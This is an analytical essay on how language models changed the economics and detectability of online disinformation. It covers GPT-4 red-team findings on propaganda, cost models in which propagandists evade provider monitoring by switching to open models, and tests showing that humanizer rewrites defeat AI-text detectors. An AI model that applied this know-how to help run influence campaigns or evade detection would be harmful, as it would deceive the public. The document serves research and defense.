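Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes the judgement in CSET's report that no autonomous system of the time could replace the whole Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that employed hundreds of people to interfere in the 2016 American election. CSET imagined senior managers giving instructions to a machine and picking the most promising results, instead of supervising teams of writers.

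Some readers found the same limits reassuring. Six days after CSET published, The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) argued that the full articles were practically useless for deceiving people, that the tweets needed heavy curation, and that troll farms could write lies more cheaply by hand. It concluded that there was "no immediate use for bad actors".

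This was partly fair, because nobody had shown that GPT-3 could run a campaign by itself, and some headlines had blurred the difference between a model working alone and one with an editor. But the conclusion was unsound even at the time. CSET had rated GPT-3 as good at medium-length stories and excellent at short messages with little human involvement, and a writing tool that needs an editor can still be useful.

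Propagandists soon settled the question by using a model themselves. DC Weekly used one to rewrite other outlets' articles with a slant, which was almost exactly the manipulation task that CSET had tried on five stories. Notes from the model left on the site show that nobody edited the results heavily.

Even before that, specialists had abandoned the idea that models' difficulty with long texts would protect anyone. In January 2023, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues argued in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that models could already replace or assist writers of long-form propaganda. Musser and Katerina Sedova, who had both worked on the CSET trial, were co-authors.

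### OpenAI's experts and GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training. Their fields included disinformation, computer security, chemistry, law and education. OpenAI published the findings in a system card, a safety report attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

On disinformation, the experts found that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially when paired with a human editor. OpenAI also warned that the model's greater coherence could make its text more believable and persuasive. Its main reservation was that hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, could make GPT-4 less effective for propagandists where reliability was important.

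This limit differs in kind from those of 2019. GPT-2's errors were often obvious, such as fires burning under water, so readers could spot them without special knowledge. The system card describes GPT-4 as able to produce "convincing text that is subtly false". Removing such errors requires checking facts, which takes longer than crossing out nonsense, but an editor who doesn't mind them can use the text almost unchanged.

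OpenAI disclosed how its choice of experts and models shaped the findings. Most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries and many years of education, which probably affected what they looked for. They tested one version of GPT-4 with few safeguards and another close to the public release. The system card includes little about the base model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, because the experts found it hard to use. OpenAI also excluded custom fine-tuning from the study. Researchers at Middlebury and Georgetown had gotten the most out of GPT-2 by fine-tuning it, so the system card's account of what people could do with GPT-4 by typing requests may well understate what someone could do by training it further.

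### Why long texts fell apart

Brown and colleagues had reported that in long texts GPT-3 sometimes repeated points in different words, inserted sentences or whole paragraphs that did not follow from what came before, and lost coherence "over sufficiently long passages". They planned to publish 500 unselected samples so that others could judge the model's writing.

One cause was GPT-3's short context window, which held about 1,500 words. By the end of a 3,000-word article, the model had no access to the first half and could easily contradict it. Developers then built models with longer windows. *Conceptual Model Interpreter for Large Language Models* (2023) gives GPT-4's window as 8,192 tokens in the standard version and 32,768 in an extended one, which is about the length of a short book. Claude Fable 5's window is about 30 times as long as the extended one.

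A short window is only part of the explanation, because the older models also drifted off topic within that window. They relied too much on the last few words and too little on what came earlier. *Coherence boosting* (2021) tested this with 5,000 documents that GPT-2 had continued. One of its measures counted how often a word reappeared long after its first use, as words do when a writer keeps to a subject. When the researchers gave distant text more weight in choosing each word, without retraining GPT-2, the measures moved closer to those of human writing. Some of GPT-2's incoherence therefore came from how people ran it, and a better method could have reduced it.

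A language model that always picks the most likely next word tends to repeat itself, so people usually have it choose at random among several likely words. *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (2023) found that this reduces obvious repetition but does not keep a long text coherent. Coherence requires the model to better learn how distant parts of a text depend on each other.

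Errors also accumulate as a text gets longer. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of making an error in each sentence, independently of the others. The chance that a text of *n* sentences contains no error is then 0.99 to the power *n*, which is 98% for a two-sentence tweet, 67% for a 40-sentence article and 2% for a 400-sentence report. Someone testing the model would therefore rate it much higher on tweets than on reports, which is roughly what CSET found with GPT-3.

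This calculation also explains why coherence improved so quickly. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.17% per sentence, the chance of a flawless 400-sentence report rises from 2% to about 50%. A reader who compared single paragraphs from the two models would barely notice a difference. In practice, one mistake makes others more likely, because a language model continues from the text so far, including its own mistakes. A long text by GPT-3 could therefore go wrong faster than this simple formula suggests, since the formula treats sentences as independent.

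Brown and colleagues suspected that making models bigger would not fix everything. They noted that GPT-3's training gave every token equal weight, so a comma counted as much as a name central to the story. They suggested that developers could instead learn from people what makes a text good, and use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding better outputs. Once GPT-4 had learned to predict text, OpenAI used this approach to train it to produce answers that human raters preferred. OpenAI reported that such training made its models more useful and easier to control.

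The last cause was that GPT-3 wrote everything in one pass. It had no outline unless someone put one in the prompt, and it could not go back to change an earlier paragraph after finding a problem in a later one. The people in CSET's human-machine teams did the planning and revising. Developers have since trained models to work through a problem before they answer, and have built agents that save a draft, reread it and change it. Even a careless second pass that catches four out of five errors would cut an error rate of 1% per sentence to 0.2%, and raise the chance of a flawless 400-sentence report from 2% to 45%. The gain is smaller if the model fails to recognise the kinds of mistakes it makes.

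### Length, consistency and editing in 2026

The length of a text is no longer a serious obstacle for models. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused in long tasks, and METR's time horizons provide independent evidence. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview can complete tasks of roughly 16 hours half the time. Such tasks have many steps, and failing at one can spoil the whole task, so the model must either make few errors or fix most of them.

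METR's tasks are mostly about software, and running a program gives its author constant feedback that writing an essay does not. A model might therefore do better on a long programming job than on a long argument of the same difficulty, and METR's figures cannot rule that out. But the reported limit was that models lost track of what they were doing after a page or two, and a model with that fault could not finish a day's work in any field.

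Keeping many fake people consistent matters more to a propagandist than keeping one long text consistent. A convincing fake account needs a home town, a job, opinions and a writing style that stay the same for months. With GPT-3, an operator had to store these details elsewhere and paste them into every prompt, where they took up space in a small context window. An agent can keep a file on each persona and read it before posting.

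Fake personas also already operate on a large scale, as on the platform of about 1,000 accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. This makes CSET's statement about the systems of 2021 a poor guide to how many people such a campaign needs today. It does not prove that software can now replace the whole Internet Research Agency, because people still choose the targets, pay for the accounts and decide on the message.

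An editor in such a campaign removes nonsense and chooses the best material, but removing nonsense has become much less necessary. Careless editing exposed DC Weekly's use of a model but did not make its articles noticeably less persuasive, so by then an editor was more useful for hiding an operation than for making its text readable.

Choosing the best material doesn't always require an editor. Ben Buchanan, who co-wrote the CSET report, told Axios in 2021 that GPT-3 let operators try many versions of a message and see which ones caught on. Operators can use software to count the clicks on each version and select messages by audience response.

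The need for an editor has *expired* as a limit on disinformation, at least for short posts and routine articles. It remains where a single mistake could expose the deception, such as the wrong letterhead on a forged government document or an error in a false story that has to survive a journalist's questions. Careful human work still helps in these cases. The cost models address what an editor costs and how reliable a model must be before an operator can do without one.

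### Invented facts

Hallucination is the limit that has lasted longest. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures it with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. The "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's failures to answer correctly that are wrong guesses rather than admissions that it does not know. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). It reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

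Each rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. If a model with a rate of 59% answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, it gives a false answer to about 24 of the other 40 and declines the remaining 16. A model that knows more can therefore make fewer false statements than a more cautious one that knows less.

The gap between 4% and 59% also means that language models are no longer equally unreliable. Someone who needs a model that abstains instead of guessing can choose one. Someone writing about a particular event can also give the model the relevant documents, and the firm's figures on guessing do not account for this.

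Models still invent facts, which could spoil a forgery or embarrass a propagandist posing as a serious newspaper. But these errors give the public little protection against disinformation. The 2021 CSET report said that false statements were less of a problem for people writing false narratives, and it described systems like GPT-3 as "more adept as fabulists than as staid truth-tellers". Incoherence hindered propagandists more, and developers have mostly fixed it.

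### What a handful of experts can establish

Expert trials are quick and cheap, and a good way to discover that something is possible. McGuffie and Newhouse knew extremist forums well, so they could tell whether GPT-3 got the vocabulary and the quarrels right. A general panel of readers would have missed much of that. A single convincing thread was enough to show that GPT-3 could write one.

The same trials are weak evidence of how often a model succeeds, although Middlebury's rule of taking the first or second attempt gives at least a rough idea. OpenAI said it picked the examples in its system card to illustrate particular dangers, so they show what GPT-4 could do rather than what it usually did. The experts also knew that a machine had written the text, and in several of the Georgetown tasks the people who wrote the prompts also judged the output. Under these conditions, testers can overrate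 a text out of enthusiasm or underrate it out of scepticism.

Failing to find an ability in a model is weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has some ability, and that testers would find it 60% of the time if it were there. If they find it, the model has it. If they don't, the chance that the model has it falls only from 50% to 29%, because they would miss an existing ability 40% of the time. If a more thorough search that would find the ability 90% of the time also failed to find it, the chance would fall from 50% to 9%.

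A model's failure is therefore more reassuring the harder the testers tried. To interpret the result, readers need to know the number of prompts, the hours of work and whether anyone tried fine-tuning. CSET's 52% would be misleading without the fine-tuning result beside it. The GPT-4 system card included some of this information, reporting that the experts had struggled with the base model and that fine-tuning was outside its scope.

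Evidence that a model can do something also tends to stay useful longer than evidence that it can't. Newer models usually keep the abilities of older ones, so a demonstration that GPT-3 could write endless tweets on a theme was informative about every major model since. Developers can train a later model to refuse such requests, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, but anyone who gets around the refusal can still use the ability. A failure applies only to one model, used in one way by one team. GPT-3 did have trouble with long articles in 2021, but that was weak evidence of what the next model would do.

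## Cost models of unreliable output

The Georgetown trials showed that GPT-3 worked best with a human editor, so its value to a propagandist depends partly on what the editor costs. OpenAI's researchers argued in 2020 that the need for a person to check the posts would limit even a bot that made sense 99% of the time. They accepted that such a bot could save labour, but did not estimate how much. Simple arithmetic suggests that even a far less reliable bot would save a lot of labour.

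### A break-even test

Suppose writing a post by hand costs *w*, generating a draft with a language model costs *c*, and checking that draft costs *r*. If a share *p* of the drafts is usable, the operator must on average generate and check 1/*p* drafts to get one usable post, at a cost of (*r* + *c*)/*p*. Using the model is therefore cheaper than writing by hand when *p* is greater than (*r* + *c*)/*w*.

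In this illustrative example, an operator wants 10,000 posts, a person needs five minutes to write a post and one minute to check a draft, and generating a draft costs almost nothing. If the checker catches every bad draft, the break-even point is one usable draft in five, because checking five drafts takes as long as writing one post.

| Method | Drafts to check | Hours of human work | Bad posts published |
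|---|---|---|---|
| People write everything | None | 833 | 0 |
| Model with *p* = 0.2, checked | 50,000 | 833 | 0 |
| Model with *p* = 0.5, checked | 20,000 | 333 | 0 |
| Model with *p* = 0.99, checked | 10,101 | 168 | 0 |
| Model with *p* = 0.99, unchecked | None | Almost none | 100 |

People need 833 hours to write 10,000 posts. Using a model that fails half the time saves 500 of those hours, and raising its reliability to 99% saves only another 165. OpenAI's researchers were right that checking limits growth. In 833 hours, people could check enough drafts from the 99% model to publish about 49,500 posts, and better models could never get them past 50,000 while they still read every draft. But that limit still lets ten people do the work of almost fifty, so it isn't very reassuring.

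Whether an operator can stop checking drafts depends on *d*, the damage a bad post does to the operation, measured in working time. If a check takes time *r* and a share *p* of drafts are usable, skipping it saves *r* on each draft and loses (1 − *p*)*d* on average, so skipping is worthwhile whenever *d* is less than *r*/(1 − *p*). With a one-minute check and a 99% reliable model, that means the damage from a bad post must take less than 100 minutes to repair. If only half the drafts are usable, the threshold is two minutes. High reliability therefore matters much more for removing the checker than for making the model worth using. A nonsensical reply under a celebrity's post does its author almost no harm, but one that exposes a thousand fake accounts could undo weeks of work.

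### Musser's estimates

Micah Musser, who had worked on the Georgetown trial, later used a test of the same form in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), estimating these costs from evidence about real operations. Press reports and job advertisements from Russian propaganda organisations suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. At those rates, a post written by a person would cost between 6 cents and $1.91, averaging 44 cents. Generating a draft with a model would cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents.

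Nobody had measured how much faster propagandists can check drafts than write posts. Based on studies of programmers who used AI coding assistants, Musser assumed that prompting a model and reviewing its draft was 2 to 10 times as fast as writing. A draft counted as usable if it needed no more than a light edit. Musser then calculated the result for 10,000 random combinations of values from these ranges.

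On average, the language model became cheaper than human writers once 25% of its drafts were usable (95% interval 12% to 51%). Most of that uncertainty came from how quickly people could check drafts. If 75% of drafts were usable, the cost of producing posts fell by just over 67%, saving about $3 million on a campaign of 10 million posts (95% interval $430,000 to $9.4 million). Musser's abstract gives the largest saving as "up to 70%" for a highly reliable model. The same inputs imply a saving of about 75% if every draft is usable, with most of the remaining cost going to pay the people who read the drafts.

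Ten million posts is a plausible size for a state's campaigns. Musser estimated from Twitter's incomplete disclosures for October 2018 to December 2021 that accounts linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million inauthentic tweets, and accounts linked to Russia about 5 million. But some of these campaigns would have saved little by using a language model, because they already relied on simple automation. Many of the Saudi and Egyptian posts were automated quotations from the Quran.

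In Musser's cost model, low wages make it cheaper both to write text by hand and to check a language model's drafts, since the same workers can do either job. Lower wages therefore reduce the dollar savings from using a language model but barely change the break-even point, unless wages are so low that the cost of generating drafts becomes significant. This answers The Next Web's 2021 objection that troll farms could write lies more cheaply by hand.

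### Monitoring works less well when open models exist

Musser also estimated how well a company can deter propagandists from using its model by closing their accounts. Musser assumed each closure would cost a propagandist between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average. If 75% of the model's drafts are usable and the only alternative is writing by hand, the company would need about a 4% chance (95% interval 0.9% to 12%) of catching the propagandist on each draft to make the model not worth using. A chance below 0.1% would make little difference. CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, Musser's summary for policymakers, describes a 10% detection rate as extremely hard to achieve in practice.

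Open models make monitoring a weaker deterrent because a propagandist can download one and use it unobserved. Monitoring can then raise the propagandist's costs by at most the cost of switching to the open model. Musser considered a case in which more than half of each model's drafts are usable and the open model is 90% as reliable as the monitored one. In that case, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts. Without an open model, it could add between just under $1 million and about $3.5 million, depending on the monitored model's reliability.

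Musser also gives $740,000 for a case in which 75% of the monitored model's drafts and 70% of the open model's are usable. This is hard to reconcile with the other result, because monitoring should be easier to escape when the open model is a closer substitute. Musser's formula gives only about $100,000 with average inputs, so the lower estimate looks more reliable.

A propagandist could also pay to improve an open model. If $600 of fine-tuning made it as good as a monitored model with a 0.1% detection rate, the fine-tuning would pay for itself in campaigns of more than about 130,000 posts. Training a perfectly reliable model from scratch for $4.6 million would pay off only above roughly 410 million posts. Musser concluded that even governments had little economic reason to build their own models for propaganda.

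### Why the need for checking was a weak reassurance

GPT-3 did need human supervision in 2020, as OpenAI's researchers reported, but that was a poor reason to expect propagandists not to use it. The need for supervision would have deterred them only if very few of GPT-3's drafts were usable or if checking a draft took almost as long as writing one, and nobody had shown either. Musser cites a later experiment in which 16 of 18 GPT-3 articles (89%) were relevant to the intended claim. Relevance is a low standard for a usable article, but that share is far above the estimated break-even point.

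The economics were already disputed at the time. Musser quotes an account of a 2020 workshop on GPT-3, where some participants thought human labour might still be cheaper and others thought automation would be much more cost-effective, though they agreed that somebody should investigate. OpenAI's researchers also based their judgement about less skilled actors on what they had seen in the forums. But the broader inference that a model is of little use to propagandists until it can work unsupervised was unsound even when it was made.

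### What changed by 2026

The falling price of generated text matters least. Musser used a price of $60 per million tokens for GPT-4. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of machine-written misinformation, lists $15 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. For a 40-token post, the cost falls from about 0.24 cents to 0.06 cents. Human labour already made up most of the cost in 2023, so even free text would not have changed Musser's results much.

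Reliability has improved more significantly. Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. The five oldest produced 83.5% of the responses that were incoherent or failed to deliver what the prompt asked for. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports that the best models it covers completed 82.5% of ordinary online tasks correctly, at an average cost of less than 25 cents. Even the cheapest models completed 58 to 60% correctly. Those tasks were not propaganda, so the scores cannot directly replace *p* in Musser's model, but they suggest that current models can easily exceed 25%.

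Automated checking changes the calculation most because it reduces the need for human checkers. If software caught nine in ten of the bad drafts in the earlier illustration, the 99% model without human checkers would publish about 10 bad posts instead of 100, still with almost no human work. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) showed that small open models running on ordinary hardware could write political posts in assigned personas and grade them without human raters. No person verified the grades, so the result doesn't show how many embarrassing posts would get through.

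Machine review can also be very cheap. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) puts the cost of ranking scientific proposals with a language model at 0.12 to 0.29% of that of human review. Judging proposals is a different task from spotting a post that would expose a fake account, but the cost gap is so large that an operator could afford to have a model read every draft many times.

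Legitimate businesses have more reason than propagandists to keep human checkers. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the cost of using language models in companies' security work, cites research suggesting that human verification becomes the bottleneck as automation gets cheaper. It also notes that full automation is often not the cheapest choice. But its model requires the finished work to be as good as a human's, and propagandists can accept lower quality.

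The Russian operation behind DC Weekly tolerated errors in its model's output. Wack and colleagues found signs that it used a model to score possible source articles for importance, probably to help choose which ones to rewrite, but it let the model's notes appear on the site. After the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, the operation quickly created several similar sites. In the break-even test, *d* was small because the operators could replace a site that their mistakes had helped to expose.

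Checking facts remains expensive. *VEX-Bench* estimates that having an AI agent fact-check an article costs several times as much as generating it, mostly because of the web searches. A newspaper or platform that wants to know whether a story is true has to pay for this, but a propagandist who only needs the story to make sense can skip it.

Open models have also become good enough for much of this work. Williams and colleagues compared the cost of producing ten news articles a day for a month. A Chinese content service would charge about $4,500. Of the two best models they tested, Google's Gemini would cost 30 cents, and the open model Llama 3, run on a rented machine, would cost $9. These figures leave out human checking, but even with an hour's work on each draft, at Musser's midpoint wage of $5.47, either model would cost less than the service if a little over a third of the drafts were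 usable.

Propagandists can switch to open models for tasks those models do equally well, so monitoring can add almost nothing to their costs beyond the work of setting up the open model. Companies' own reports show that some propagandists still use monitored services. Musser had expected this, because propagandists may prefer a convenient tool to a cheaper one.

### Accounts and attention

Musser modeled only the cost of producing posts and noted that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives prices for one part of that expense, the text-message verification that a new account needs. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost $0.26 on average in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan. Verification of fake American Facebook accounts worked more than 90%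 of the time with one provider but 21% of the time with another large provider, so a buyer there would need almost five attempts on average for each working account.

Language models can save little money for buyers of the cheapest propaganda. An earlier study cited by the Cambridge researchers found that about $10 could buy 200 fake comments, or roughly 5 cents each. That price is just below the low end of Musser's range for writing a post by hand, and the buyer doesn't have to supply any accounts. A language model might increase the seller's profits, but it can't save the buyer more than 5 cents a comment.

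Getting people's attention can cost far more than producing the text. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a political chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which only about 5 cents, or little more than 1%, paid for running the model.

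They estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, depending on how the campaign recruited people, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But they assumed that chatbots would work as well in a real campaign as in their survey experiments, while advertisements would have only 1% of their experimental effect. The median expert they consulted had suggested 14% for advertisements, which would reduce the $100 to about $7. They also found chatbots hard to scale, estimating that showing their Meta recruitment advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 57,000 votes.

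Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a Twitter campaign in 2016, before language models were available. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) cite research showing that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that coordinated AI agents could do better by finding receptive communities, adapting to replies and working with little human oversight. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) notes that the components of such systems are emerging, but nobody has yet shown fully autonomous networks to be in wide use.

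## Tests of whether machine-written text can be recognised

Cheap posts are of little use to a propagandist if readers or platforms can tell that a machine wrote them. OpenAI and others therefore began testing in 2019 whether people or software could recognise the output of language models. Within about a year, ordinary readers could no longer tell it from human writing. Software also struggled for a time, but it now does much better than the early researchers expected, at least on long texts that nobody has tried to disguise.

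### Three types of detector

Solaiman and colleagues described three types of detection software in their 2019 report on GPT-2, and OpenAI built one of each. It tested them on a mix of GPT-2's output and human-written web pages, where guessing would have been right half the time.

OpenAI tested a simple classifier that looks only at vocabulary. It counted each word and each pair of neighbouring words in a text, gave less weight to those common across texts, and learned from labelled examples which ones suggest machine writing. It was 88% accurate on text from the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) and 74% accurate on text from the largest (1.5 billion). In those tests GPT-2 could pick any word in its vocabulary, however unlikely. When OpenAI restricted it to the 40 most likely words at each step, accuracy rose to 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest.

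A language model can also detect machine-written text without extra training. It assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and the tester labels the text as machine-written if the total probability is high enough. The full GPT-2 recognised text generated by choosing each word from the 40 most likely with 83 to 85% accuracy, which was worse than counting words. Accuracy fell to 76% when OpenAI fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews and kept the original model as the detector.

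The most accurate method was to fine-tune a language model on examples labelled as human-written or machine-written. OpenAI used RoBERTa, a model that takes in the words on both sides of each position and isn't built to generate text. It recognised the full GPT-2's output with about 95% accuracy, and needed roughly 70 words of text to get above 90%. Its accuracy depended heavily on its training examples. Versions trained only on text in which each word was chosen from the 40 most likely options scored about 99% on such text, but about 50% on text generated without that limit. Training on text generated with a more varied method of choosing words largely fixed this.

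Even 95% accuracy is less useful than it sounds when machine-written posts are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 posts are machine-written and a detector is wrong about 5% of posts of either kind, it catches 95 of the machine-written posts but also flags 495 human ones. About five out of six flagged posts are therefore false positives.

### The traces that generators leave

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built Grover, a model that writes news articles in the style of a chosen website, and trained versions of it to recognise its own articles. The largest version was 92% accurate on articles from a generator of the same size. On the same generator's articles, a mid-sized Grover detector was 80% accurate and a detector built on an equally sized GPT-2 was 70% accurate. Accuracy stayed near 50% when detectors were trained on 256 or fewer articles from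 the generator and none from a related model.

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* argues that machine-written text can be recognised by its lack of unlikely words. Its generator, Grover, chose each word only from a pool of likely ones that together had, say, 96% of the probability. Human writers don't follow this rule. If each word a person writes has a 96% chance of being in the pool, the chance that all *n* words are in it is 0.96 to the power *n*. That is 44% for a 20-word post but less than 2% for a 100-word paragraph. A long text without a single unlikely word therefore probably came from a machine. A detector that closely resembles the generator is best at spotting such text because it can best identify the words the generator would have excluded.

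Zellers and colleagues concluded that keeping text generators private would leave defenders with few options, and they shared their own generator with researchers. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this conclusion, because RoBERTa, a different model from the generator, recognised GPT-2's output better than a fine-tuned GPT-2 of equivalent capacity did.

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) built a tool, *GLTR*, that makes the same trace visible to people. It colours a word green if it is among the ten words a language model rates most likely at that point, yellow if it is in the top 100, red if it is in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. Machine-written text comes out mostly green and yellow. They tested the tool on 35 students, who judged five texts without the colours and, after a short tutorial, five with them. Accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. The students had no training in spotting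 machine text, but they were taking a university course in language processing, so the general public might have gained less.

A generator could evade the colours by choosing more unlikely words, but Gehrmann and colleagues pointed out that this would make its text less coherent. Solaiman and colleagues described a similar trade-off in a study of human raters. People had the most trouble recognising text made from only the most likely words, which software recognised most easily. A propagandist in 2019 therefore had some difficulty fooling both people and software with the same text.

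### Readers and GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI's researchers tested whether readers could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. They took 25 headlines from newser.com and had models of different sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. About 80 Americans per model rated each article on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". The researchers left out "I don't know" answers when calculating accuracy. They also included articles from a deliberately bad model to check that people were paying attention.

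| Model that wrote the articles | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% |
| 13 billion | 55% |
| 175 billion (the full GPT-3) | 52% |

Readers trying to tell whether articles were written by the full GPT-3 were right 52% of the time (95% confidence interval 49 to 54%), close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was also 52% for articles of about 500 words, which is surprising because GPT-3 tends to drift in long texts. For the most convincing article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, only 12% of readers' judgements were correct. The researchers selected the articles by program, which makes the results stronger evidence than a few hand-picked samples would be.

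Some researchers suggested that software might be better than people at recognising machine-written text, and called for more research on it. In OpenAI's 2019 report, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they "cannot draw strong conclusions about automated detection in the short run", because existing detectors made errors and researchers often assumed an adversary who did little to evade them. They expected the output of larger models to be harder to detect, and pointed out that if a model imitated human writing perfectly, nothing in its text would distinguish it from a person's.

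### The low point in 2023

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI released a new detector for text from many models. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that the detector caught 26% of the AI-written texts in a deliberately difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. At those rates, if half the texts checked were AI-written, about a quarter of the texts it flagged would be human-written. The detector was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and OpenAI withdrew it in July because of its low accuracy.

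Other detectors were biased against some groups of writers. OpenAI had warned that its own detector could be confidently wrong about writing unlike its training examples. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. Of these essays, 89 were flagged as AI-written by at least one detector, and 18 by all seven.

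OpenAI's GPT-2 detector was reported to be 95% accurate in 2019, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that later evaluations found much lower rates. Any reassurance drawn from the 2019 figure that platforms could filter out machine-written text was *unsound when made*. OpenAI had never offered that reassurance, and its own tests had already shown how much the result depended on the length of the text and the generator's settings.

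### Software catches up

Commercial detectors have become much better since then. University of Chicago researchers tested several on passages ranging from news to restaurant reviews, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Pangram was nearly flawless while others did worse. The research group Epoch AI found that Pangram flagged none of 495 human passages as AI-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and its competitor GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts from before 2022 and caught every AI text in the test.

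The largest comparison, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), covers 36,427 documents. In it, the detector Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the texts that AI had written entirely, and wrongly flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English. One of the researchers works at Pangram's maker, so this is not an independent test of Pangram, but its result agrees with those of the other tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% and wrongly flagged one human text, although nobody had trained it specifically as a detector and the researchers only asked it who had written each document.

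General-purpose models have become better at recognising AI prose as their own writing has improved. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o was 55% accurate in 2024, GPT-5.2 was 75% accurate in 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 was 94% accurate in late 2026. OpenAI had foreseen that better systems would help both sides, but its expectation that larger models' output would be harder to detect has so far been wrong for long, unedited texts. Desai and colleagues also found that the best models could name the company behind 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but at most 35% of texts from eight other developers' models.

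Of the three types from 2019, the trained classifier has lasted best. Pangram is a trained classifier, as RoBERTa was. Methods that score text by its probability have become almost useless against the newest models. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) tested two of them on passages from mathematical papers, and they caught no more than 1.3% of the passages written by leading models when allowed one false alarm per thousand human passages. In *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), two such detectors rated rewrites by 2026 models as more human than the human originals. GLTR also relies on probability, so it would probably be little help to a reader now.

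Trained detectors also miss some kinds of machine-written text. When Huang and colleagues gave Pangram 4 text extracted from PDF files, it caught 69% of the leading models' mathematical prose but only 32% of their proofs. Their own detector, which they trained on images of such passages, caught 93% of the prose and 92% of the proofs. This suggests that unusual kinds of writing still contain traces of machine authorship, but that a detector has to be trained to find them.

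### Edited and disguised text

Detectors perform much worse when a person and a model have both worked on a text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which no modern language model could have written. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash polish each abstract or write a new one from the article, then ran the results through Undetectable AI, a commercial "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors.

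| Text | Flagged by Pangram 3.2 | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original human abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Human abstract that AI had polished | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract that AI wrote from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All the AI versions after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4.0% |

An honest author who asks a model to improve the wording is therefore far more likely to be accused than a cheat who pays for a humanizer to disguise the text. Karr and colleagues tested only one humanizer and did not check whether its rewrites kept the original meaning. A change in meaning would probably matter less to a propagandist than to a scientist.

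Disguising machine-written text doesn't always work this well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, instructed OpenAI's o1-Pro to write news-style articles that would pass as human. An earlier version of the detector Pangram still detected 90% of them, and GPTZero detected 47%. In *Humanized but Still True?*, one new detector flagged 57% of disguised texts, though at a setting that would also flag 5% of human ones. Detection evidently depends on the combination of disguise and detector, and a propagandist can test a text on several detectors before posting it.

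Detectors' false-positive rates also depend on how people use the scores. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on university application essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted less confident results and counted "mixed" essays as AI-written.

The claim that software can recognise machine-written text has therefore *held* only for long, undisguised texts, and even for those it failed for a while around 2023. It remains largely *untested* for the short posts that suit propagandists best. The documents in Desai and colleagues' collection average 751 words, and a 20-word comment contains far less evidence of whether a machine wrote it.

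### Most readers still guess

Ordinary readers still struggle to recognise machine-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people recognised AI-written personal profiles with 50 to 52% accuracy, and notes that training people to spot GPT-3's text raised accuracy only to about 55%. Most of the studies in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, also found that people performed at or near chance. One of the better results came from German university lecturers, who recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

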